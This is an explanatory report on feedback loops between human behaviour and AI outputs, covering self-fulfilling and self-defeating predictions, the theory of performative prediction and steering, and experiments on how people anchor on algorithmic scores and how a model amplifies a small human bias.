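# Feedback loops between human expectations and AI outputs, and whether AI should reproduce expectations or produce new results

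## What a feedback loop between people and algorithms is

A feedback loop between people and an algorithm is a cycle in which the algorithm's outputs change what people do, and the algorithm later learns from data on the changed behaviour. For example, a music streaming service records the songs its listeners play. Its software uses that record to work out which songs tend to attract the same listeners, then lists suggestions on each person's home screen. Some people play suggested songs that they would not have looked for themselves. The service adds those plays to its record and later uses the record to build the next version of the software. A song that the first version happened to favour now has more plays than it would otherwise have had, so the second version is more likely to rank it highly.

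The software here is a model, a program whose outputs depend on a large set of adjustable numbers. Training a model means adjusting those numbers until its outputs fit a collection of recorded examples, called the training data. Retraining repeats the adjustment with newer records, which is how last month's behaviour influences next month's outputs.

The music service runs a recommendation system, which ranks items for a person based on what that person and others chose before. A decision system applies a rule to a prediction. For example, a lender predicts how likely an applicant is to repay and grants the loan if that likelihood is high enough. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, learns from a very large body of text to predict the next word, and produces new text by predicting one word after another.

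### The four steps

All of these systems go round the same circuit.

1. Record behaviour. People's actions go in and a dataset comes out, for instance rows stating that a certain listener played a certain song at a certain time.
2. Fit a model. The dataset goes in and a trained model comes out, which can score pairings of listener and song that the dataset never contained.
3. Show the output or act on it. The model's scores go in, with some rule for using them, and something that touches a person comes out: a ranked list, a refused loan, a paragraph of text.
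4. People respond. The list, the refusal or the paragraph goes in, along with everything else that moves people (their friends, their money, the weather), and new behaviour comes out, ready for recording.

*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann et al., 2023) uses lending as an example of such a loop. A model predicts each applicant's chance of repayment from measurable features, such as a credit score, and the lender approves the loan if the prediction reaches a fixed threshold. If the loan is approved, the borrower later repays or defaults, and the features and outcome enter the training data as a new pair.

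Retraining alone does not create a feedback loop. A weather service can refit its model every night on the day's rainfall, but its forecasts do not affect the rain, so they do not change the data the model learns from. Engineers call this arrangement open-loop, and a closed loop needs all four steps to connect. Pagan and colleagues use the term "feedback loop" somewhat more broadly than the definition above. They include cases in which the model stays fixed and only its inputs change, as when a borrower repays a loan, their credit score rises, and the same model gives them a better answer next time. From here on, this report uses the narrower sense, in which the changed behaviour reaches the training data.

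Language models can form feedback loops with people in more than one way. People publish text that a model wrote, and developers later collect it from the web as training data. People also rate a model's answers, and developers train on the ratings, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Human-AI coevolution* (Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2025) treats the ratings as a distinct loop, because human judgement shapes the next model, whose answers then influence later judgements. A loop can also involve just one person. *Impact Assessment of Human-Algorithm Feedback Loops* (Matias and Wright, 2022) describes a phone keyboard that suggests words to its owner and adapts its suggestions to the messages the owner then writes.

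Pedreschi and colleagues propose the name "human-AI coevolution" for the whole process of mutual influence, and for a field that would study it. They concede that librarians and friends have always influenced what people read and hear, but argue that AI has made recommendations more widespread, more persuasive and more completely recorded, while speeding up the cycle and making the resulting system more complex. The more complete record seems the most important of these changes for the loop as defined here, because it can be used to retrain the algorithm regularly. A librarian's advice also changed what people borrowed, but lending records were not routinely used to revise that advice.

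Researchers outside the companies seldom see that trace, however. Pedreschi and colleagues complain that the available datasets typically record people's choices without the recommendations that came before them, and don't show how often the platform retrained. *Social Physics* (2026) adds that such systems often reach everyone at once, which leaves no untreated group for comparison. Much of the research therefore relies on simulation. In *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) start from real listening histories and let each simulated listener pick from the recommended list with a set probability, and otherwise from the listener's own pool. They retrain the recommender on the resulting plays at regular intervals, and in their runs each individual's listening becomes less varied over time. Simulation lets researchers vary the probability of following a recommendation,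 but the listeners' choices are modelled rather than observed.

### Predictions that make themselves true or false

In the fourth step, a prediction can change what it predicts. Sociologists described this effect long before anyone trained software on user data. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, Robert K. Merton (1948) gave the example of a fictional bank in 1932. The bank is sound, but a rumour spreads that it is insolvent. Enough depositors believe the rumour and withdraw their money to ruin the bank. Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as an initially false account of a situation that provokes new behaviour, which makes the account true. He contrasted it with predictions of the return of Halley's comet, which do not affect the comet's orbit.

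Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, describes a process in which someone believes something, acts on the belief, and thereby makes it true. In a bank run the process repeats, because each withdrawal makes the remaining depositors more likely to believe the rumour. Biggs also requires that at least some of the people involved mistakenly think the belief merely reflected the facts. This rules out the case of British drivers, who keep left because they expect other drivers to, but know that this is the reason. To tell a self-fulfilling belief from one that was right all along, Biggs asks what would have happened if the belief had been different. When a teacher thinks a pupil is gifted and the pupil does well, the test is whether the pupil would have done worse if the teacher had thought them mediocre.

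The mistake about causal order matters a great deal once a model retrains on data that its own outputs have influenced. Merton observed that the prophet will point to the course of events as proof of having been right, and he called the result a "reign of error". Suppose the music company checks its recommendations against later plays and finds that people did play the recommended songs. This could happen because the model judged their tastes correctly or because the list made those songs easier to play. Accuracy on such data can't distinguish the two explanations, but the company could do so by asking Biggs's question, withholding the recommendation from some listeners at random and comparing how often each group plays the songs. The effect can be harsher in lending. Pagan and colleagues describe a lender who judges a customer to be at high risk of default and so charges a higher interest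 rate, which makes default more likely.

The opposite case is the self-defeating prediction, which Merton called the "suicidal prophecy" and discussed only in a footnote. The standard examples come from road traffic, such as the weekend in July 2011 when Los Angeles closed a stretch of the Interstate 405 freeway. More than half a million vehicles use that stretch on a typical summer weekend, according to Access Magazine's *Carmageddon in LA* (2015). Officials expected jams for miles around and told drivers to stay away, some in lurid terms. Drivers did, and the Los Angeles Times' *In ‘Carmageddon,’ some see road map for the future* describes clear streets and freeways, with much lighter traffic even far from the closure. *Making 'Carmageddon' a Weekend Habit* (Fortin, 2011) quotes counts for one nearby freeway, which fell from 75,000 vehicles on the Saturday before to 55,000 on the Saturday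 of the closure.

In a case from Vienna, a numerical forecast can be compared with the outcome. The city closed part of its inner ring road during the 2008 European football championship, and Frey, Leth and colleagues (2011), in *Predicted Congestions Never Occur*, modelled the closure with standard traffic software. A counting point near the closed section had recorded 46,159 vehicles on an average working day the year before. The software predicted 49,972 during the closure, but the counter recorded 45,340. Frey and colleagues attribute the lower count to the publicity campaign before the event.

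That explanation is plausible, but the Vienna figures do not establish it. They come from a single counting point, where traffic rose slightly, from 41,578 to 42,001 a day, when weekends are included. More importantly, the software assumed that every displaced driver would still make the same trip by car, so it would have predicted too much traffic even if nobody had heard a warning. Frey and colleagues also report a case from Heidelberg in which the jam did arrive. After the city turned a car lane into a cycle lane, the rush-hour queue grew to 1,400 metres, then shrank to its old length or less as drivers adjusted to the road itself rather than to a forecast. A forecast is self-defeating only if the forecast itself changes people's minds. Los Angeles is a better example because officials broadcast the prediction of gridlock directly to drivers, though nobody can observe the same weekend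 without the warnings there either.

Traffic warnings used to influence drivers only occasionally, but navigation apps have made the feedback between forecasts and drivers continuous. Graf, Harks and colleagues (2022) point out in *Machine-Learned Prediction Equilibrium for Dynamic Traffic Assignment* that learned predictions of delay influence which roads drivers take, and that drivers' choices then change the traffic patterns on which the forecasting models are based.

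### Gain

Whether a loop matters depends largely on its gain, which is the size of a disturbance after one full turn of the loop relative to its size before. Suppose the music model overestimates a song's appeal by 100 plays a week. The service shows the song more prominently, and listeners give it extra plays. If those extra plays lead the next version to overestimate the song by 50, the gain is 0.5, and the error falls to 25 and then 12.5 on the next two turns. If the gain is 1.1, the error grows to 110, 121 and about 133. An initial error *e* becomes *e* × *g*ⁿ after *n* turns, where *g* is the gain. After ten turns, the error is about 0.1 plays with a gain of 0.5 and about 259 plays with a gain of 1.1.

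When the gain is one, a prediction causes exactly the outcome it predicts, so there is nothing to correct in the next version and the error stays at 100 permanently.

The gain is the product of the effects at each step. For example, an overestimate of 100 plays might lead to 60 extra plays, and the company might train the next version half on the new plays and half on older records unaffected by the recommendations. If the new version's estimate is a simple average of the two halves, its error is 30 and the gain is 0.3 (0.6 × 0.5). The gain is lower when listeners ignore the recommendations or when the company includes unaffected records in the training data.

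Even a stable loop, in which a single error fades, can amplify an error that recurs. If a flaw in the software adds a new error of 100 on every turn, a gain of 0.5 gives totals of 100, 150 and 175, which approach 200. The limit is the new error divided by (1 − *g*), where *g* is the gain. At a gain of 0.9, the same flaw therefore produces a total error that approaches 1,000, ten times the error added each turn.

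The gain is negative when a prediction is self-defeating. If a forecast is 100 cars too high, drivers avoid the road, the recorded traffic is unusually low, and the retrained forecast comes out too low. With a gain of −0.5, the successive errors are 100, −50, 25 and −12.5 cars. The errors also alternate between too high and too low if the gain is −1.1, but they grow each time.

This arithmetic assumes a linear loop, in which doubling the error doubles the response. Real loops are nonlinear. For example, a song cannot gain more listeners than the service has, so an error that grows by a tenth each turn must eventually slow down. Pagan and colleagues explain that systems theorists call a loop positive, or reinforcing, if it amplifies disturbances and negative, or balancing, if it damps them. Reinforcement guarantees runaway growth only in linear systems, since saturation can bring a nonlinear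 reinforcing loop to rest. A balancing loop may still oscillate out of control.

A feedback loop can also reduce errors. In one of Pagan and colleagues' simulations, a recommender's initial estimate of one group's interest in an item is 0.2 too low on a scale from 0 to 1. As the recommender collects the group's clicks, the estimate moves toward the true value, and after 50,000 steps the error is almost zero.

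### Two questions, and three senses of novelty

The size of the gain in a given system and the loop's effect on people's tastes or beliefs are questions of fact, even if they are hard to answer. A separate question, about aims, is whether a designer should build a system to return what people already expect or to produce something they don't expect.

"Expectation" has two meanings here. It can be a belief about what will happen, like that of Merton's depositors, or something a person wants and anticipates from the system, like the familiar songs a listener hopes for when opening the app. "Reproduction" means designing a system to return what its human data or its users' expectations already contain.

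After a few turns of the loop, the record of what people play is partly a record of what the service showed them, so a designer who sets out to reproduce people's tastes will also reproduce some of the service's earlier outputs. But measuring the gain does not settle what the designer should aim for. A service whose loop has a gain near zero might still offer its listeners only music they already know well, and people can reasonably disagree about whether that is a fault.

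Novelty, the alternative to reproduction, has three senses, and arguments about it go wrong when they slide from one to another.

A result can be new to the user even if it is common in the training data. For example, a 20-year-old may hear a famous 1970s band for the first time, although millions of other people know its songs and the training data include many of them. Barlacchi and colleagues include this kind of novelty in their simulation by filling a fifth of each listener's own pool with items that the listener has never played.

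A language model can produce results that are absent from its training data. For example, if someone asks for a birthday poem about a particular plumber and a particular dog, the model can write lines that appear nowhere in that data, even if every rhyme is familiar.

A result can also be new to the world, such as the first proof of a mathematical statement. This is a stronger condition than absence from the training data. A model trained on text up to March may work out a proof that a mathematician published in May, so the proof is absent from the data but already known.

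The three senses also differ in how they can be checked. A listening history settles the first, and a search of the training data mostly settles the second. The third requires a search of everything people have written down, and usually an expert who knows where to look. A page of random letters is almost certainly new in all three senses, so a designer who aims for novelty also needs a way to judge quality.

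## When a model's predictions change what it predicts

Drivers who believed the Los Angeles traffic forecast made it false by reacting to it. This raises an old question about whether a published forecast about people can still be correct after they respond to it. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) recounts the economist Oskar Morgenstern's 1928 argument that it cannot. He argued that an economic forecast with enough authority and reach causes economic activity that changes the outcome being forecast. Morgenstern concluded that economic theory and statistics alone could not make economic forecasting possible.

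### Forecasts that allow for the reaction

*The Predictability of Social Events* (Grunberg and Modigliani, 1954) distinguishes private predictions, which don't affect events, from public ones, which can. It argues that a forecaster who knows how people will react can look for a public prediction that comes true because of the reaction. Herbert Simon reached the same conclusion that year in a paper on election forecasts.

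Suppose a candidate will win 60% of the vote if nobody publishes a forecast. If a pollster publishes "60%", some supporters stay home and the candidate gets 54%. If the result always equals 66 minus a fifth of the published figure, the pollster can publish "55%" and be right, because 66 − 11 = 55.

Simon's argument that some forecast will match the result it causes can be drawn in a square. The horizontal axis is the published forecast, from 0 to 100%, and the vertical axis is the result it causes. The diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right contains every point where the two are equal. A line from the left edge to the right edge shows how people respond to each forecast. If that line is drawn without lifting the pencil, it must touch the diagonal somewhere. A forecast where they touch is called a fixed point, because publishing it causes the result it predicts.

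Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, restated the result cautiously, claiming that in most self-defeating cases at least one correct public prediction exists "conceptually". But to find it, a pollster has to know the response line. Voters may shift toward the leading candidate (the bandwagon effect) or the trailing one (the underdog effect), and Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues, in *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions*, note that published findings differ on how strong each effect is.

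Simon's argument also requires that a tiny change in the forecast never cause a jump in the result. That is doubtful for elections, where forecasts of 49.9% and 50.1% make different headlines. *Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem* directly attacks Simon's use of the mathematics. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found a different problem in a model of market trade under uncertainty. A statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it draws on a very narrow class of data, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy.

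### From one forecast to a model

In 2020 Juan Carlos Perdomo and three colleagues restated the problem for machine learning and named it performative prediction, meaning that using a model changes the distribution of the data it predicts. The economists had studied one central forecast of one number. A machine learning model instead makes a separate prediction for each person from that person's features, and people may respond by changing their features as well as their outcomes. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a family that buys books after learning that a model uses the number of books at home to predict a student's success.

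Write θ for the model's adjustable numbers. The distribution map, D(θ), assigns to each possible model the distribution of data that people would produce if that model were in use. A loss is a penalty for a wrong prediction, such as the squared difference between prediction and outcome. Risk(θ, D) is then the average loss of model θ on data from distribution D. Ordinary machine learning treats D as fixed. The performative risk of a model is its average loss on the data that its own use produces:

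PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ))

There are now two ways to define the best model. A performatively stable model has the lowest risk of any model on the data that its own use produces, so retraining on that data leaves it unchanged. A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk, which is measured for each model on the data that its own use would produce. If people do not react to the predictions, the two definitions are equivalent. Otherwise, a model can meet one definition without meeting the other.

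Stability is much easier to check than optimality. A company can collect data while the model is in use, refit the model and see whether it changes. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a stable model to an echo chamber, since the data never contradict it. To check optimality, the company would need data produced under every rival model, which requires putting each rival into use. However, if the company knows how strongly the data can respond to a change in the model, it can sometimes rule out a bad rival using data collected under a similar model.

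### When retraining settles down

Suppose a video service predicts how many minutes a day its viewers will watch, and queues up that many minutes of video. A longer queue leads people to watch more. If the service predicts θ minutes for everyone, viewers watch 10 + 0.5θ minutes on average. The first model predicts 0, so viewers watch 10 minutes. The service retrains and predicts 10, and they watch 15. The next predictions are 15 and 17.5, and the sequence approaches 20. A model that predicts 20 is stable because viewers then watch as many minutes as it predicts.

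Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining always converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ / β

The sensitivity, ε, is a limit on how far the data move when θ changes by one unit. The Wasserstein distance measures this movement as the smallest average distance the data points would have to shift to turn one distribution into the other. In the video example, if everyone responds alike, one more predicted minute adds half a minute to each person's viewing, so ε is 0.5.

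The other two quantities describe the loss. Strong convexity, γ, is the minimum for how sharply the loss curves upward as θ moves away from its best value. When γ is large, the data determine the best model more precisely. Smoothness, β, is a limit on how much the slope of the loss changes when a data point moves by one unit. When β is large, a small change in the data can change the best model a lot. For squared error, both γ and β equal 2, so the condition becomes ε < 1.

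The theorem also shows that each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ, so that ratio is an upper limit on the loop's gain. In the video example the ratio is 0.5, and the distance from 20 halves each round, going from 20 to 10 to 5 to 2.5.

If viewers respond more strongly and watch 10 + 1.5θ minutes, the service predicts 0, 10, 25, 47.5 and then 81.25 minutes, and its predictions keep growing until people run out of hours in the day. The equation has a fixed point at −20 minutes, but viewing time can't be negative, and retraining moves the predictions away from that point.

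Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain that convergence is not guaranteed if any of the three assumptions fails. Retraining can still converge, however. If the predictions changed only how much viewing varies from person to person, and not its average, ε could be large, but retraining with squared error would settle after one round because the average is the single prediction that minimizes squared error.

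Training data that the model has not affected lowers the gain, as with the music service. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) replaces the ratio εβ/γ with (1 − α)εβ/γ, where α reflects how much of the data is independent of the model. In the runaway example, if 40% of the training data is independent, the ratio falls from 1.5 to 0.9 and retraining converges, though slowly.

The timing of new versions also matters. A company can launch an updated model after every new record, or collect more records and refine the update before launching it. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, frequent launches work well when people respond weakly to the model's predictions. When people respond strongly, the model converges faster if the company waits longer between launches, but this requires more data.

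### Lowering error by steering people

Convergence tells the video service nothing about whether 20 is a good place to end up. Suppose long queues also make viewing more variable, because some people watch to the end and others give up early, and that the variance is 2θ. Retraining still follows the same path, since the averages have not changed. The expected squared error of a model in use is the square of its average miss plus the variance:

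PR(θ) = (10 − 0.5θ)² + 2θ

| Prediction in use (θ) | Average viewing | Variance | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 100 |
| 10 | 15 | 20 | 45 |
| 15 | 17.5 | 30 | 36.25 |
| 16 | 18 | 32 | 36 |
| 17.5 | 18.75 | 35 | 36.56 |
| 20 | 20 | 40 | 40 |

The optimal model predicts 16 minutes, although its viewers watch 18 on average. Its total error is still smaller than the stable model's because shorter queues make viewing much less variable.

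Retraining moves the prediction past the optimum, and the service's engineers would have no reason to notice. When they replace the prediction of 15 with 17.5, their data indicate that the error will fall from 36.25 to 30. Once the new model is in use, viewers respond to it and the error rises to 36.56. Every later round appears to be an improvement in the same way, while the actual error climbs toward 40.

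Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split performative risk into two parts, learning and steering. Learning means fitting the current data better, and steering means changing the data so that a low error becomes possible. Suppose the service is at the stable model and switches from 20 to 16. On the current data, the switch raises the error from 40 to 56. But it also changes how people behave, which lowers the error by 20, to 36.

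A system can therefore become more accurate by making people more predictable. In this example, light viewers are more predictable, so the system gains accuracy by reducing viewing. If heavy viewers were more predictable, it would gain accuracy by increasing viewing. A recommendation system can similarly become more accurate by changing what users like. The company can cause this without intending to, just by comparing models on their error in use and keeping the one with the lowest.

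The service could gain only 4 out of 40 by steering, and *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) acknowledges earlier findings that stable models can come close to the optimum. But the paper also proves that the gap can be arbitrarily large. In some problems the only stable model is the worst model available, and retraining converges to it.

A telephone network shows how this can happen. A company supplies θ subscriptions at a total cost of θ²/2, and people will pay 0.75θ for each one because a bigger network is worth more to them. The company treats the current price as fixed and chooses the most profitable size, which is equal to that price. Here the "model" is the choice of size and the loss is negative profit, but the mathematics is the same. With 8 subscriptions the price is 6, so the company cuts the network to 6 subscriptions. The price then falls to 4.5, so the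 company cuts again, and repeating this drives both the network and its profit toward zero. If the company had capacity for 10 subscriptions, it could have earned 75 − 50 = 25 by supplying them all. The convergence condition holds throughout, since ε is 0.75 and both γ and β are 1.

### Accurate predictions that explain nothing

Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, returned to Morgenstern's question without assuming that people respond smoothly to predictions. In practice, responses often change abruptly. School counsellors, for instance, often give extra attention to students whose predicted chance of graduating is below a fixed threshold. Perdomo proved that accurate prediction is still always possible, as long as outcomes lie in a bounded range and predictions affect only outcomes, not features.

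"Accurate" here means calibrated, so events forecast at 30%, for example, happen about 30% of the time. Perdomo's result covers a stricter standard, multicalibration, which also requires calibration within each of many groups of people.

The method uses algorithms designed to make forecasts against a hostile opponent, who sees each forecast before choosing the outcome. Over many rounds, the forecasts are still nearly calibrated. People reacting to a forecast cannot disrupt calibration more than this opponent can, so the guarantee also applies to them. After *n* rounds, the forecaster has *n* forecasting rules and picks one at random for each new person. For many families of groups, the remaining error shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*.

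Perdomo then gives an example in which such a forecast is useless. The example is abstract, but it could describe a model that forecasts whether students will finish school and cannot tell the students apart. The true chance turns out to be one percentage point higher than the forecast if the forecast is 50% or less, and one point lower if it is above 50%, so no single forecast is correct. But a forecaster who picks at random between 50% and a number very slightly above it will be right on average.

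The calibrated forecast, near 0.5, is stable, but it is as uninformative as a forecast can be. Each student either finishes (1) or doesn't (0), so its squared error is about 0.25, the highest possible in this problem. If the model instead predicts 0 for everyone, only 1% finish, and if it predicts 1 for everyone, 99% finish, so the error is 0.01 in both cases.

Perdomo argues that forecasters should look beyond calibration and use their influence. The example also shows a problem with low error as a goal, since predicting that everyone will fail and predicting that everyone will finish get the same score. A designer who prefers one outcome has to include that preference in the loss, which Perdomo notes is possible.

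*When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) compares two kinds of clinical model. One predicts death, and a high-risk prediction can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, after which the patient dies. The other predicts that a discharged patient will soon be readmitted, and a high-risk prediction can prompt follow-up care that prevents this. Judged against later records, the mortality model appears accurate and the readmission model appears wrong, even if its predictions helped prevent readmissions.

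Fybish and Susnjak describe two attitudes to predictions that change what they predict, drawn from the philosopher Donal Khosrowi. On the appraisal view, a model's influence can be good, and people should judge it by its effects. On the mitigation view, modellers should predict the response to their predictions and correct for it. Khosrowi finds neither view satisfactory, because appraisal may let modellers' values undermine the credibility of their predictions, while mitigation may give up real benefits.

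### How far a firm can steer people

The video service could lower its error only because its predictions changed how long people watched. Hardt and other colleagues proposed a measure of this kind of influence, called performative power. To calculate it, one chooses a population, a set of actions the firm could take, and a way of measuring how much a person's data changes. Performative power is the largest average change per person that any one of these actions would cause.

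A firm with no performative power can learn to predict people's behaviour but cannot change it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare it to a business that must accept the market price because it is too small to affect it. In a simple theoretical model, a monopoly has the most performative power, and a firm gains power when it can personalise its predictions. If two firms offer services that are perfect substitutes, neither has any performative power, because users can switch without losing anything. Few real services are perfect substitutes, so that last result is best read as a limiting case.

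*Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) explains why ordinary records seldom show what people would have done if a different action had been taken. Suppose a lender sets interest rates by a fixed formula from applicants' features. Two applicants with the same features always get the same prediction, so the lender cannot use the data to separate the effect of the prediction from the effect of the features.

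Mendler-Dünner and colleagues identify conditions under which a prediction's effect on the outcome can be recovered. Some randomness in the predictions is enough. Predictions that come in steps, such as loan grades, are also enough, because applicants just above and just below a cut-off are nearly identical but are treated differently. A model much more complex than the true relationship can also make this possible. In each case, the company must have recorded its predictions alongside the outcomes.

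Researchers have measured steering by experiment in online search. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report a randomised study that used a browser extension to estimate how a search result's position affects clicks. Consistently moving the first result down could distort as much as 66% of its traffic. They use this number to estimate how much of the traffic to a price-comparison website Google could influence. The question comes from the European Commission's case against Google over the favourable placement of Google's own comparison service.

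Hardt and Mendler-Dünner suppose that 80% of the site's visits from search engines come through Google, and that 70% of those come while the site is one of the top two results. They reduce the 66% effect found in the experiment by a fifth to allow for a smaller effect in second place. Multiplying 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.66 gives about 30%. They present every figure except the 66% as part of a thought experiment, although the 80% is close to a figure in the Commission's decision, which put Google's share of traffic to such services at up to 82% in 2012.

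Using the largest measured effect is reasonable because performative power concerns the most a firm could do rather than what it usually does. The estimate assumes that one person's clicks don't affect another's. It also covers only clicks, which can change as soon as a list is rearranged. A firm that can redirect 30% of a rival's visitors may have much less power over what those visitors want or believe.

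### Memory and sudden responses

The basic theory assumes that people have no memory. Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that the population reacts to every model as if it were the first one anyone had used. If the video service cut its prediction from 20 to 16, viewers would immediately behave as though they had never seen the longer queue. Real habits take time to change, and old outputs can persist in the data. For example, a displayed house price can influence a sale that later estimates use. *Performative prediction in a stateful world* is among the works that drop the assumption that people have no memory. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report that retraining can still converge when the response builds up over time, but the condition on sensitivity has to cover the population's earlier state as well as the current model.

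The convergence theorem also assumes that the data respond gradually to changes in the model. This assumption fails in strategic classification, one of the most studied settings, where people change their features to get a better prediction whenever the benefit outweighs the effort. Applicants slightly below a lender's threshold make the change and those far below it don't, so a small move in the threshold can shift the data suddenly. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe how retraining can converge if everyone behaves strategically, but no stable model exists if even a small fraction of people do not. Assuming that people respond with some random variation removes much of the problem, and is probably closer to how they behave.

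The theorem also fits modern neural networks badly because their loss is not convex in the parameters θ. Two networks with very different parameters can make the same predictions, and people react to the predictions. Later work therefore measures sensitivity by how far the predictions change, which makes it possible to prove that retraining converges without assuming convexity in θ.

Most of these results also assume the company observes the whole population. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) studies a company that learns only from a sample, such as an app's existing users, but wants to draw conclusions about everyone who might use the app. In the worst case, existing users behave as the app predicts while the wider population does the opposite, so the company's data confirm a model that fails on new users. The paper proves limits on how bad this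 can get and shows that the more a model changes people's behaviour, the less its operator can learn from the resulting data. Surprisingly, retraining on the distorted sample can tighten those limits.

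## How people move toward a displayed price or score

Retraining converges if people respond weakly enough to a model's outputs, but the theorem takes the strength of that response as given. That strength depends on what people do when they see a number, such as an estimate of their home's value or a prediction of their own behaviour.

One reason people move toward a number is anchoring, the tendency to keep a judgement close to a figure they have just seen. *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (Bauer and Gill, 2023) describes two explanations from psychology. People may start from the figure and adjust too little, or the figure may bring to mind facts that fit it. A homeowner who sees an estimate of $500,000 may think first of neighbours' homes that sold for about that much.

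People may also trust the machine. This can be reasonable, because relying on an estimate with smaller errors than their own will usually improve their judgment. But they rely on it too much when the machine's errors are larger than they believe.

A score about a person can also give them an excuse. If a manager hires someone despite a prediction that they will perform badly, the new employee may decide that the manager doesn't mind poor work and make less effort. Psychologists and economists call this kind of ambiguity "moral wiggle room" because it lets people act selfishly without feeling guilty.

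### Telling people their scores

Bauer and Gill tested what happens when people learn how an algorithm has scored them. In their experimental game, an investor starts with 10 units of money, each worth ten US cents, and either keeps them all or gives them all to a borrower. If the investor gives them, the borrower receives 30 units and can return any number, including none. The investor profits only if the borrower returns more than 10.

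All 566 participants played the borrower. They first filled in a questionnaire, and a machine learning model used 12 of their answers to predict whether they would return more than 10 units. The researchers had trained the model on 1,048 observations from an earlier study of German students, and it predicted correctly about 63% of the time on test data. The investors were 25 other people who had made their choices in a pilot study, so the borrowers' decisions affected real people's pay.

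Bauer and Gill assigned each borrower to one of five groups. One group saw no prediction. The other four learned of a prediction by either the model or a rule based on human experts' judgements, and learned whether the investor had seen it. Before finding out which prediction applied to them, borrowers said how much they would return under each. This let the researchers observe responses to predictions that the model had not made.

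| What borrowers learned | Average return if predicted to return more than 10 | Average return if predicted to return 10 or less | Return they thought the investor expected, if predicted to return 10 or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prediction | 12.15 | 12.15 | 12.56 |
| Model's prediction, unseen by investor | 13.22 | 10.45 | 9.14 |
| Model's prediction, seen by investor | 13.45 | 9.13 | 5.79 |
| Experts' prediction, unseen by investor | 13.58 | 10.74 | 10.27 |
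| Experts' prediction, seen by investor | 13.77 | 12.03 | 6.37 |

(The group without a prediction made only one choice, so its average appears twice.)

When the investor had seen the model's prediction, a favourable prediction raised repayments by 10.7% and an unfavourable one lowered them by 24.9%. Whether the investor had seen a favourable prediction made no significant difference to repayments. Bauer and Gill attribute the increase to anchoring, since knowing the prediction was enough to produce it.

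After an unfavourable prediction, borrowers returned less if the investor had seen the prediction and handed over the money anyway. They also thought the investor expected much less back. This fits the idea that the prediction gave them an excuse to return less. But borrowers reported these beliefs after choosing how much to repay, so some may have been justifying their choice, although being paid for accurate guesses gave them an incentive to answer honestly.

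The excuse had little effect on repayments when the prediction came from experts. Borrowers again thought the investor expected only about 6 units, but they returned 12. Bauer and Gill suggest that borrowers saw investors who ignored an expert's warning as kinder than those who ignored an algorithm's, because they believed investors trusted experts more. But investors expected the experts and the model to be about equally accurate.

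The predictions changed behaviour mainly when they were wrong. Bauer and Gill used a separate survey question to estimate how each borrower would normally behave. Borrowers who seemed inclined to return more than 10 units returned 9.49 after an unfavourable prediction that the investor had seen, compared with 13.73 without any prediction. Those who seemed inclined to return 10 or less returned 12.46 after a favourable prediction, compared with 9.41 without one. Correct predictions had no significant effect. The survey question matched what people did in only 63% of cases in the group without predictions, so it is a rough guide.

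As a result, the model's accuracy was 19.4% higher when borrowers and investors both knew its predictions than in the group without them. Its score on a common measure of how well a model ranks people, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.567 to 0.603. The model was still poor, but it appeared better because some of the people it had been wrong about now behaved as it predicted. These results would give a lender more reason to follow the model next time, and retraining on them would build the changed behaviour into the next version.

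Simply telling people their score can therefore help make it come true. People who learn their score only after the decision are too late to correct the data behind it, but they can still change how they behave. Bauer and Gill suggest safeguards rather than secrecy: letting people correct their data before a company scores them, telling them that a score is only a probability, and explaining why a decision-maker overrode it.

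The effects may be smaller outside the laboratory. Participants played the game once for a few dollars, while a real borrower who repays less may face penalties and a worse credit record. Asking each person to respond to both predictions may also have exaggerated the contrast, though Bauer and Gill cite earlier work that supports the method. The excuse is also available only when someone overrides an unfavourable score, which investors in the pilot did just 15.4% of the time.

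### How a small bias can grow

Bauer and Gill never retrained their model on the borrowers' behaviour. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) traces a bias from people into a model and then into other people, using experiments with 1,401 participants in total.

In the main experiment, 50 people each saw 100 sets of 12 faces for half a second per set and judged whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Half the sets were sadder, but people chose "more sad" 53% of the time. The researchers then trained a neural network on the 5,000 answers, and it classified 65% of new sets as sadder when only half were. A network of the same design trained on the correct answers was 96% accurate and had almost no bias, so the bias came from the human answers.

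The bias grew because the participants' answers were noisy as well as slightly biased. Glickman and Sharot showed this by training the network on artificial labels. When the labels were correct except for a 3-point tilt toward "more sad", the network had a 3-point bias. When the labels were random with the same tilt, it classified every set of faces as "more sad". If the faces give no clue to the label, no strategy does better than always answering "more sad", which is right 53% of the time. The real participants were right 63% of the time, so their answers contained some information about the faces but also a lot of noise.

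The network's answers then influenced a new group of 50 people. On their own, they chose "more sad" 49.9% of the time. They then judged each set, saw the network's answer and could change their own. When the network disagreed with them, they switched 33% of the time. The share of "more sad" among their first answers also rose, from 51% in the first block of trials to 61% in the last. They gave these first answers before seeing the network's response to that set, so they must have learned its bias rather than simply copied it.

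The bias did not grow in the same way when people learned from other people. A second group studied the original participants' answers and then chose "more sad" 55% of the time, not significantly different from the original 53%. A third group saw the second group's answers and did not change significantly from its own starting point. Its members changed their answers only 11% of the time when the answer they saw differed from their own.

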